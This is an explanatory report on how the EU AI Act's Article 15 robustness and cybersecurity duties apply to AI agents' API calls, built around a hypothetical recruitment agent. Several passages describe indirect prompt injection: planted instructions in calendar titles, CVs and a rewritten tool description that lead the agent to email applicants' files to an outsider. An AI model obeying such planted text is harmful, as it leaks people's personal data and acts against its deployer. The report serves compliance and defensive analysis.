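# Robustness and cybersecurity of AI agents' API calls under Article 15 of the EU AI Act

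## What happens when an AI agent calls an API?

An AI agent is an AI system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions using external tools. Most of these actions go through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or an action from another. For example, a travel site uses an airline's API to get fares, and a payroll program uses a bank's API to make a transfer. Programs have called APIs for decades, but by following code that a developer wrote in advance. In an agent, a language model decides during the task which API to call and what to request. Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure against attack. It does not mention agents or APIs, so determining how it applies to an agent's calls requires understanding what a call consists of.

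The European Commission notes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the term "agent" has no legal definition, but finds broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its environment and executes actions that may affect it. The Commission gives a function call as an example of such an action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, emphasizes self-direction in *Trustworthy agents*. Under its definition, an agent decides for itself how to reach the user's goal, in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five functional traits and treats one of them, the use of external tools, as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

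A recruitment agent at a hypothetical mid-sized employer reads CVs, queries an internal applicant database, checks interviewers' availability in a calendar hosted by another company, and emails candidates. Nannini and colleagues list CV screening, scheduling interviews through a calendar API and drafting emails as typical actions of recruitment agents. They place these agents in the AI Act's high-risk class.

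### One call, step by step

Suppose a recruiter types: "Find a time for Ms Okafor to meet Mr Keller in the week of 14 December."

The application, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, sends the model this sentence and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that sets out the arguments it accepts. The calendar tool might have the name `find_free_slots`, the description "Returns free times for an interviewer" and the arguments `interviewer` and `week`. The model receives all of this as text. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that the company's API inserts the definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions for the conversation, in a syntax that OpenAI has trained the model on.

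The model then writes a structured request, known as a tool call, instead of an ordinary reply. The call names `find_free_slots` and gives `m.keller` and `2026-12-14` as arguments. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives only the tool's schema and, later, the result, not the code behind the tool.

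Ordinary code then reads the request, validates it and runs the matching function. *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, a teaching text from Aalto University, sums up this division of labour as the model selecting and the application executing. The developer decides how much to validate. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls adhere to the schema, which rules out a missing week or an invented field but not a well-formed request for the wrong person's calendar. OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the recruiter has opened Ms Okafor's file, code can supply her applicant number so that the model cannot write a different one.

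The function turns the tool call into an API call, typically a request over the internet to the calendar service. It attaches a credential, such as a secret key or token, which the application stores and the model does not need to see. The calendar service checks the credential, treats the call as a valid request from the employer's application, and responds. The request usually does not show whether a person, a script or a model chose the arguments.

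Finally, the application adds the answer to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model, including the recruiter's message and the model's earlier request. The model then produces either a final reply or another tool request, which starts the cycle again. It can also produce several requests at once. One sentence from the recruiter may therefore lead to several calls, from looking up Ms Okafor's record to sending her an invitation.

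Some tools don't run in the developer's code. Anthropic offers versions of web search, web page retrieval and code execution that run on its own servers, where the model can search, read the results and search again before the developer's application receives anything. The application ordinarily gets a record of those calls after they have run. Developers can inspect each call before it runs only for tools that their own code executes.

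### How this differs from a chatbot

When an AI agent calls an API, code acts on the model's output, whereas a person reading a chatbot's answer can ignore it. If an employer's agent writes the wrong address into an email call, a rejection letter reaches the wrong candidate before anyone at the employer has looked at it.

Tools that act also account for a growing share of agents' tool use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorted about 177,000 published agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, by whether they perceive, reason or act. According to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), "action" tools, which change something in the outside world, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. That share is based on downloads, so it reflects what developers installed more than what agents then did, and it excludes tools that companies build privately.

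The other difference is how the software handles the API's answer. Conventional software stores the answer in a variable, and code fixed in advance determines what can happen to it. A calendar entry titled "Cancel all interviews" is just a string of characters. An agent adds that title to its context, the running text from which the model works out what to do next. The same context holds the developer's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the tool descriptions. Message formats label which part is a tool result, and developers train models to respect the labels. But the model still has to interpret them, and no ordinary code inside it prevents it from treating a result as an instruction. This allows indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent will read.

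Developers can't close this opening by stopping API results from influencing the model, because an agent that ignored those results would be useless. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, part of a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry, for example when a message says that a departure date must be in the future.

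Vendors call the machinery between the model's text and the outside world the "action layer", a term the AI Act does not use. NHIMG's *Action Layer* entry, from a site about machine identities, places the layer at the point where an identity goes from having permission to using it, and notes that definitions vary across vendors. Aziro's *Agentic AI Action Layer*, a vendor's article, applies the term to tools, APIs and execution engines. In the recruitment agent, the action layer would include the tool definitions, the code that executes calls, the credentials and the connections to services.

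### Who controls the service at the other end

Google Cloud's *Core concepts of AI agents* separates internal functions and services, which a company's own team writes, from external third-party APIs. Security depends on who controls the code, the data and the permissions.

The employer runs its applicant database. Its staff maintain the code, decide which records to keep and set each account's permissions, so an administrator who thinks the agent has too much access can quickly reduce it. But the applicants, not the employer, wrote the CVs in the database.

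The hosting company has most of this control over the calendar. It writes the code, can change how it behaves and stores the entries on its own machines. It also decides which permissions exist, and the employer can only choose among them. If the host offers "read the whole calendar" but not "see free and busy times", the agent gets the titles and notes of every meeting even if it doesn't need them. Outsiders contribute data here too, since anyone who sends Mr Keller an invitation writes a title that the agent may later read.

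An agent can reach either sort of service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in November 2024, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its software development kits. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The agent's application, called the host, opens one client for each server. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the host places their names and descriptions in the model's context, as *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes. When the model picks a tool, the client forwards the call and the server executes it. The loop is the same as before, except that the tool definitions and the executing code are in the server instead of the developer's program.

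So control depends on who wrote the server and where it runs. The author might be the employer's team, the calendar company or a stranger who published some code. A remote server runs on the service's infrastructure, as Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* explains, while a local one typically runs on the user's machine. A local server "runs with your user account permissions", according to MCP's documentation as quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI*. Unless something else confines it, it can open any file the recruiter can open, even if it lists only a few simple tools.

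In both cases the server's author supplies text that the model reads before it makes any call, and the specification allows the list of tools to change over time. Servers can also label their tools, and Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* page requires tools to declare whether they only read data or can modify and delete it. But the specification tells clients not to trust these labels unless they come from a trusted server. This is the right rule, because a tool labelled "read-only" can still delete data if its code does so.

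According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, the host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. It mandates no particular way for users to interact with tools, so products that support MCP can differ in whether anyone sees a call before it runs.

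The model is often also a third-party service. When the recruitment agent reads a CV, the application sends its text to the company that hosts the model, even if the document store and the database are on the employer's own network.

### Permissions and the confused deputy

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access to a system. Authorisation is a separate check, which one NIST definition describes as verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. The calendar service authenticates when it recognises the employer's token. It authorises when it confirms that this token may read Mr Keller's calendar, but neither check establishes that the recruiter wanted the calendar read.

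A permission scope is a named limit on what a token allows, for example reading events but not creating them. Scopes are a feature of OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act at a service without sharing a password. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorising agents' access. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties that can be involved: users, hosts, clients, servers, authorisation servers and the APIs or databases behind them, often in different organisations. Each party has to know whose tokens to accept.

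Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its current task needs. A NIST requirement, reproduced by CSF Tools in *03.01.05*, applies this rule to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits an agent well. The rule is easy to state for a fixed program, because a developer can list every call in advance. Booth and colleagues leave open how to apply it to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The recruitment agent, for example, may have to write to a candidate, a hiring manager or a referee whose address appears only in a CV. Limiting it to known addresses would make some legitimate tasks fail, while allowing every address would also permit messages that nobody meant to send.

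A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate permissions. The name comes from Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could choose which file the compiler wrote its debugging output to. The operators had also let the compiler write to a system directory because it kept statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. One user chose the billing file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy concluded that the compiler had both the user's authority and its own, with no way to specify which to use for a given file.

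An agent is in much the same position, since it holds the employer's credentials and acts on text that other people wrote. If anything, its position is worse, because the model chooses the tool and every argument that the code leaves open, whereas the user in Hardy's story influenced only one file name. The MCP specification partly addresses this by recommending that servers check the caller's rights on every call that refers to a stored object, because the object's identifier "is a name, not a capability". Knowing an applicant's number should not be enough to open the file. The check helps only if the call carries the recruiter's own authority. If the agent uses a single account with access to every applicant, its request for any applicant's file will pass the check.

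### The recruitment agent's tools

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that different people control. The recruitment agent has four tools, and each one moves data across a trust boundary.

| Tool | Who runs the service | Credential | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_cv` | Employer (document store) | Service account, read-only | Text by applicants comes in |
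| `search_applicants` | Employer (applicant database) | Database account, read-only, all open vacancies | Applicants' answers come in; personal data goes to the model's host |
| `find_free_slots` | Calendar company, through its remote MCP server | OAuth token, read scope | Tool descriptions and event titles come in; interviewers' names go out |
| `send_email` | Outside mail provider | OAuth token, send scope for one mailbox | Messages go out to any address |

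Three of the four credentials are read-only, so `send_email` is the only tool here that can change anything outside the agent, and the employer cannot count on being able to recall a sent message. The reading tools can still affect what is sent, because their output is in the context when the model writes an email's recipient and body. The mail provider checks the token but not whether the email relates to the vacancy, so it will deliver to any address the model supplies.

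## Which agents must meet Article 15, from when, and who is responsible?

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and a system is high-risk because of the use its provider intends for it. The recruitment agent's tools, credentials and connections therefore don't determine whether it must meet the article. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that agents need no category of their own, because the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (the broadly capable kind on which most agents run) already cover them. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. An agent that is not high-risk may still be subject to lighter requirements, such as transparency towards the people it deals with.

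The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, is the most detailed official account of the high-risk test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. At the start of December the Commission's page still offered only the draft. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police the Act, to start from the Commission's reading anyway, so a provider who departs from it should keep a written record of the reasons.

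### The two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes to high-risk classification, one based on product and one based on use. The product route covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product. The product must also require a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

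The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act this summer. The regulation narrows what counts as a safety component. A system that serves only convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a surgical robot, an agent that orders spare parts would normally not be a safety component, but one that limits the force of the robot's arm would be.

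An agent that is high-risk by the product route does not always have to meet Article 15. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B of Annex I, and Article 15 is not one of them. The amendment moved machinery into Section B, so the provider of an agent that acts as a safety component in an industrial machine must follow the security rules in machinery law instead. For products in Section A, the Commission can limit Article 15 where product law already protects people equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

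Office agents are more likely to qualify as high-risk through their use than as part of a regulated product. Annex III gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services.

Even a listed use does not always make a system high-risk. Under Article 6(3) the provider may exempt a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
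- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that comes later.

Meeting one of these conditions is enough, but the European Commission interprets them narrowly. The exception is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. Providers assess for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document the assessment beforehand and register the system in an EU database. The high-risk duties then no longer apply to the provider or the deployer, which is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting (here, the employer). A market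 surveillance authority can overturn the assessment, and can fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### The recruitment agent and the meeting-notes agent

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The Commission's examples of exempt systems in the draft include one that only organises information from CVs into a searchable database, one that schedules interviews through the company's calendar, and one that sends applicants a personalised acknowledgement. Considered separately, the recruitment agent's `read_cv`, `find_free_slots` and `send_email` tools resemble these exempt systems.

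The result changes if the provider sells the agent for requests such as "Invite the five strongest applicants to interview," because the agent then has to compare people. The European Commission treats scoring, ranking and shortlisting as high-risk even where a recruiter can override the output, because the output only has to influence the decision appreciably. Comparing applicants' suitability is also profiling, which rules out the exception.

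Adding a recruiter who approves every invitation would not help the provider. The Commission considers that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether Annex III covers the system. At most, human involvement helps to show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory.

Under the Commission's draft, systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore would not exempt a module that schedules and emails applicants by selling it separately from the high-risk module that ranks them. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons calls the treatment of modular systems one of the draft's more practically relevant clarifications. It may be the most important one for an agent that calls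 APIs, because it makes the calendar and email calls part of the system that has to comply.

It is less clear how far this applies. The Commission leaves the exception open to procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed the decision, such as a stand-alone scheduler to which a recruiter gives names. But another paragraph denies the exception to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning the purpose of the whole. Read literally, that would deny a scheduler the exception merely because an agent uses it. The drafting looks unfinished, because the paragraph cites an earlier one about natural persons, not agents. The narrower reading fits better with the principle that a system's purpose determines its classification.

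A meeting-notes agent could use the same model, calendar server and email tool to read the calendar, transcribe the meeting and email notes to the participants. No entry in Annex III covers this use, so Article 15 does not apply. Yet a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation could make either agent act against the employer's interests, and leaked notes from a board meeting might damage the company more than a leaked CV. The Act classifies systems by the harm their use can do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a poor guide to how easily someone can attack them.

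The meeting-notes agent can also change risk class even if its API connections stay the same. If its provider adds a score for each employee's contribution and markets it for appraisals, the agent falls under point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers monitoring and evaluating workers. If it rates job candidates from interview notes, it falls under point 4(a).

### General-purpose agents

Many agents have no fixed task. For example, a provider might advertise an office assistant as able to work with "any of your business tools", and some customers will connect it to their applicant database.

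The European Commission would look at everything the provider publishes about the assistant. If those materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, and the assistant is high-risk from the start. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, if a demonstration video shows the assistant shortlisting job applicants, the assistant is high-risk even if the terms of service forbid using it for recruitment.

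A provider could contest this argument in court. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and the Commission notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose. Yet the draft relies partly on foreseeability to include uses the provider didn't mention. Until someone contests this, it is safer for providers to state the excluded uses in all of these documents and not to market the system for them.

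If a provider has done this and an employer sets the assistant to rank applicants anyway, responsibility can move to the employer. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, including Article 15. The article sets no threshold for what counts as a change of purpose. An employer that writes recruitment instructions for the assistant and connects it to the applicant database has probably changed its purpose. The case is weaker if a single recruiter pastes in CVs against company policy. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

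A company that loses the provider role in this way must normally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. But the amended Article 25(2) releases an original provider from this duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. The employer would then have to show that the assistant is robust and secure without any right to its technical documentation.

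### Dates, existing systems and fines

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's page, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Many guides still give the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Article 25* page is a safer place to check because it uses the consolidated text of the Act as at 27 July 2026, the day the amendment entered into force, and labels the changed passages.

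In the recitals of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late technical standards and to member states' delay in setting up authorities and assessment procedures. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and guidance, according to the think tank CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), but the legislators chose fixed dates. The deadline will therefore apply even if the standards are late again, unless the legislators amend the Act further.

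Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that reached the market before its deadline only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The amendment has replaced the 2 August 2026 cut-off that the Commission's draft still gives. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

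This matters for agents because providers regularly swap the underlying model or add tools, and it is unclear whether a new model is a significant change of design. The Act's recitals equate the term with "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But an agent from before the deadline never had such an assessment, so there is no baseline to measure the change against. CERRE reported in June that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, was working on guidelines about substantial modification. A provider that plans to keep updating its agent would be unwise to count on the reprieve.

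The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. The 2026 amendment extends the lower limit to small mid-caps, the next size up, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The amendment also applies these fines to breaches of Article 25(2), such as failing to help a successor, and Article 25(4), such as failing to conclude an agreement with a supplier.

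National market surveillance authorities normally enforce these requirements. The AI Office enforces them instead when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system built on it, with exceptions such as Annex I products. For example, a model developer that sells its own recruitment agent answers to the AI Office, while a vendor that builds the same agent on another company's model normally answers to a national authority.

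### Who owes what

In this example, a software vendor sells the recruitment agent to the employer under the vendor's name. If the employer had built the agent itself, or had commissioned it and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

| Party | In the example | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Software vendor | Make the system meet Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements; report serious incidents |
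| Deployer | Employer | Use, oversee and monitor the agent as Article 26 requires |
| Model provider | Company whose model the vendor uses | Separate duties for general-purpose models; written agreement with the vendor |
| Supplier of an API or tool | Calendar company | Written agreement with the vendor, unless the open-source exception applies |

Under Article 26, the employer must use the agent according to the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The article does not require the employer to make the agent secure. The employer must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell its workers and applicants that it uses the agent. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk, it must stop using the agent and inform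 the vendor and the authority. A public employer must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the agent. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

These duties depend heavily on the instructions. If the vendor writes that customers may connect only listed calendar services, an employer that connects an unlisted one is in breach. If the vendor writes nothing, the employer has little to follow and the vendor has little to rely on.

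Article 25(1) lists two ways to become a provider besides changing a system's purpose. The first is to put one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, as a staffing agency might when it resells the vendor's agent under its own brand. The second is to substantially modify a high-risk system. An employer may well do this if it connects a background-check service to the agent, so that the agent begins to weigh applicants' credit records.

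The model provider's duties come from a different chapter of the Act and do not include Article 15. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026. A vendor does not become a model provider by lightly adapting the model to recruitment. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's threshold for a "new" model as a modification that takes a third of the computing power used to train the original.

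Under Article 25(4), the vendor and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for the high-risk system must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. An API that the agent calls fits the words "tools" and "services". The article exempts third parties that make tools, services or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not those that supply general-purpose models. Someone who publishes an MCP server under such a licence therefore has no obligation to the vendor under this article. The vendor must still make the agent secure and find out for itself what the server does.

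The obligation in Article 25(4) fits less well where the employer chooses the service. If the employer connects its existing account with a calendar company, the agent vendor may never have dealt with that company, yet the article calls for an agreement between the two. A calendar company with millions of customers is also unlikely to negotiate with every agent vendor. It would probably offer standard terms instead, and it is unclear whether these would contain enough for the vendor "to fully comply", as the article requires.

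### When attackers break into the calendar supplier

Suppose that in March 2028 attackers get into the calendar company's systems and rewrite the description of `find_free_slots`. The new description contains an instruction to email each candidate's file to an outside address before checking any dates. The model follows this instruction for two days, and every credential is valid throughout.

The vendor bears the most responsibility under the AI Act. A break-in at another company does not excuse the vendor or prove that it broke the law, because its duty concerns the system it sold, including how that system handles hostile text from a supplier. An authority would want to know whether the vendor had foreseen such an attack, whether the agent accepted changed tool descriptions without any check, and why the agent could send applicants' files to an unknown address. It could also ask for the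 written agreement with the calendar company. The vendor would be in a much weaker position if it had assumed that its supplier was safe.

The vendor may also have to report a serious incident. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, this duty falls on the provider and starts on the same dates as the other high-risk rules. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a mass leak of applicants' files could well qualify. The Commission has issued draft guidance on how to assess whether the AI system caused the incident, which could easily be disputed when the attack began at a supplier.

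The employer must stop using the agent and inform the vendor and the authority. The employer's logs may be the best evidence of what left the mailbox. The employer is responsible for ignoring the vendor's instructions, for example by giving the agent wider mailbox access than the vendor specified or by leaving nobody in charge of oversight. It is responsible for the agent's design only if it has become a provider itself. It also has separate duties towards the applicants under data protection law.

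The calendar company, where the attack began, faces the least liability under the AI Act. It is not the provider of a high-risk system, so Article 15 does not bind it, and it could be fined under the Act only for failing to conclude the agreement or give the help that Article 25(4) requires. Article 25(4) does not mention warning the vendor of a break-in, so a careful vendor would add that duty to the contract. The calendar company's other liability depends on its contracts and on other cybersecurity and data protection law. The model provider is in a similar position. Its model followed the planted instruction, but the vendor has the duty to build an agent that withstands such instructions.

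All of this assumes that the Act's high-risk rules apply to the agent. If the vendor put the agent on the market before 2 December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since, neither Article 15 nor the duties in Articles 25 and 26 would apply in March 2028. The applicants would then have to rely on data protection law and any other claims they have under national law.

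## Does Article 15 cover an agent's API calls?

Article 15 does not mention agents, tools or APIs, and neither do Recitals 75 to 77, which explain it. Its coverage of a high-risk agent's API calls therefore has to be inferred. The inference is good for the agent's own side of each call, but a provider needs to know which words support it, because an authority or a court would start from those words.

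Vendors sometimes present this inference as if Article 15 stated it. Salt Security, which sells API security, claims in *EU AI Act compliance starts at the action layer* that Article 15 "is explicit" in extending protection to a system's actions as well as its outputs. The article does not say this, and its paragraph on attacks mentions "use, outputs or performance" but not actions. Salt Security also claims that Recitals 99 and 100 explicitly address chains of agents, but both concern general-purpose AI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 99* gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Recital 100* explains when a system built around such a model also counts as general-purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification are a better basis for treating linked agents as one system.

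Sources also cite the cybersecurity duty under different paragraph numbers. It is Article 15(5) in the published Act. Nannini and colleagues cite it as Article 15(4), its number in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Salt Security places part of it in Article 15(3), which is about declaring accuracy.

### What the five paragraphs require

In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The robustness duty in paragraph 4 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within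 it or in its environment. The cybersecurity duty in paragraph 5 requires it to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

Accuracy may seem remote from API calls, but it affects how a provider measures robustness. As Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain, researchers typically test a model on ordinary data and again on disturbed data, then compare the scores:

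robustness gap = accuracy on ordinary cases − accuracy on disturbed cases

The Act lets the provider choose the accuracy metric, and a convenient choice can hide a failure. Suppose the recruitment agent books 92 of 100 interviews correctly when the calendar API responds normally, and 78 of 100 when some responses arrive late or with fields missing. The gap is 14 percentage points, and a smaller gap would mean better robustness. If the provider instead counts every test in which the agent reports a booking to the recruiter, the agent might score 95 both times and show no gap, although some candidates have invitations for the wrong time. A sensible metric for an agent has to check its API calls and their effects.

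The Act does not define "lifecycle" or consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistency, but accept that how much variance is tolerable depends on context. An agent's score can drift even if its provider changes nothing, for example because the calendar company renames a field.

### The case for coverage

Article 15 applies to the AI system, and the model is only one component of it. Nolte and colleagues list databases, user interfaces, network communication components and the processing of a model's inputs and outputs as other components, and they read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component. A draft cybersecurity standard from two of Europe's official standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026), similarly lists system interfaces alongside the model as parts of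 a system. On this view, the code that executes `send_email` is part of the recruitment agent, just as the model is, so a vendor can't comply merely by buying a well-tested model.

Nolte and colleagues would then combine the components' results into a measure of the system's overall performance, which is risky for an agent. If a hidden instruction in a CV makes the agent email a stranger, `read_cv` has still returned the right document and `send_email` has still delivered the message to the address it received. Both tools would pass their own tests, and the failure would appear only when they were tested together. Nolte and colleagues mention interdependencies as one challenge in evaluating a whole system, but for agents they may well be the main one.

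The word "outputs" in paragraph 5 also covers more than a chatbot's text. The Act's definition of an AI system, which the European Commission quotes in its draft guidelines, lists content and decisions among the outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A tool call that cancels an interview fits that description. Salt Security's contrast between outputs and actions therefore has little basis in the Act, since an agent's action is an output that code has carried out. The word "use" also covers an attack that gets the agent to collect applicants' files, because the provider never intended that use, even if the agent still books interviews correctly.

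Recital 76, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses the word "behaviour" where the article uses "outputs", and "behaviour" fits agents even better. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but they explain the reasons for the articles, and courts use them to interpret the law.

Paragraph 4 comes closest to mentioning APIs. It singles out errors that occur because of a system's "interaction with natural persons or other systems", and an API is a way to interact with another system. Under this wording, the vendor has to build an agent that copes with an insecure or unreliable calendar service, but does not have to repair the service itself.

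Paragraph 5 also covers more than the attacks it names. Its list begins "shall include, where appropriate", and Nolte and colleagues read it as non-exhaustive. Nannini and colleagues infer that any standard implementing the cybersecurity duty for systems that call tools must address how the architecture manages privileges. "Must" may be too strong, since the paragraph requires solutions appropriate to the risks. But an agent with unlimited access to a mailbox probably could not be resilient against someone trying to alter its use.

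### Stolen tokens and insecure endpoints

A narrower reading would limit the cybersecurity duty to attacks that work because the system contains AI. A stolen access token, or an MCP server that answers requests without checking who sent them, would then be a conventional cybersecurity problem for other laws to address. CEN-CENELEC's draft seems to support this reading because it covers only AI-specific cybersecurity, though it notes that conventional requirements continue to apply. The attacks listed in paragraph 5 are also AI-specific.

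The rest of the Act's wording does not support the narrower reading. The first sentence of paragraph 5 refers to "system vulnerabilities" without qualification, and AI-specific vulnerabilities appear only in the later sentence that introduces the list. Nolte and colleagues treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities. Recital 76 is clearer because it includes attacks on the system's "digital assets or the underlying ICT infrastructure", and it calls on providers to take that infrastructure into account as appropriate. An access token is naturally a digital asset, and an endpoint is part of the infrastructure.

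Recital 77 of the AI Act indirectly supports the broader reading. It covers high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products. Such a system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates this. A general product security law deals largely with conventional weaknesses, so this rule would make little sense if the AI Act's cybersecurity duty had nothing to do with them. The rule does not extend to robustness or accuracy, and the provider's risk assessment must still consider AI-specific vulnerabilities.

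Article 15 may not cover token theft that bypasses the agent. Suppose a thief copies the token for the recruitment mailbox and sends messages directly through the mail provider. The agent works as before, so the thief has not altered its use, outputs or performance, and the binding text of paragraph 5 hardly applies. Recital 76 does cover this case, because it adds attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". If the thief instead uses a stolen credential to rewrite calendar entries that the agent reads, the agent's outputs change and the article applies directly.

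Nolte and colleagues propose telling the two kinds of vulnerability apart by imagining the AI model replaced with a program that follows fixed rules. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. A hidden instruction in a calendar title is AI-specific because fixed code would never act on it. A stolen token would still work whatever software the employer runs, so that vulnerability is not AI-specific.

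The agent's permission to email any address is harder to classify. It would remain if a fixed program replaced the model, which makes it conventional, but it would do little harm if that program wrote only to the candidate on file. The danger comes from combining the permission with a model that outsiders can steer. The legal duty applies either way, since both weaknesses are system vulnerabilities. But a vendor that relies on the draft standard alone could overlook the permission, because the standard covers only AI-specific weaknesses.

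### Where a hidden instruction belongs

A characteristic attack on agents is to hide an instruction in an API response, such as a calendar title that tells the agent to forward applicants' files. The Act does not name this attack, but CEN-CENELEC's draft calls it indirect prompt injection and defines it separately from the attacks the Act lists.

| Category | Wording of Article 15(5) | Definition in CEN-CENELEC's draft | Does the hidden instruction fit? |
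|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Input designed to cause the model to make a mistake | Input with a small perturbation that leads to very different, unwanted behaviour | Article: yes. Draft: doubtful |
| Model evasion | Same wording as for adversarial examples | Attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data set | Manipulation of training data, including data used in inference or retrieval | Article: no. Draft: yes |
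| Confidentiality attack | Named without explanation | Attack on a system's confidentiality, for instance by extracting training data, model parameters or system prompts | Only if it seeks confidential information |
| Indirect prompt injection | Absent | Instructions embedded in data that the system later processes as input | Yes |

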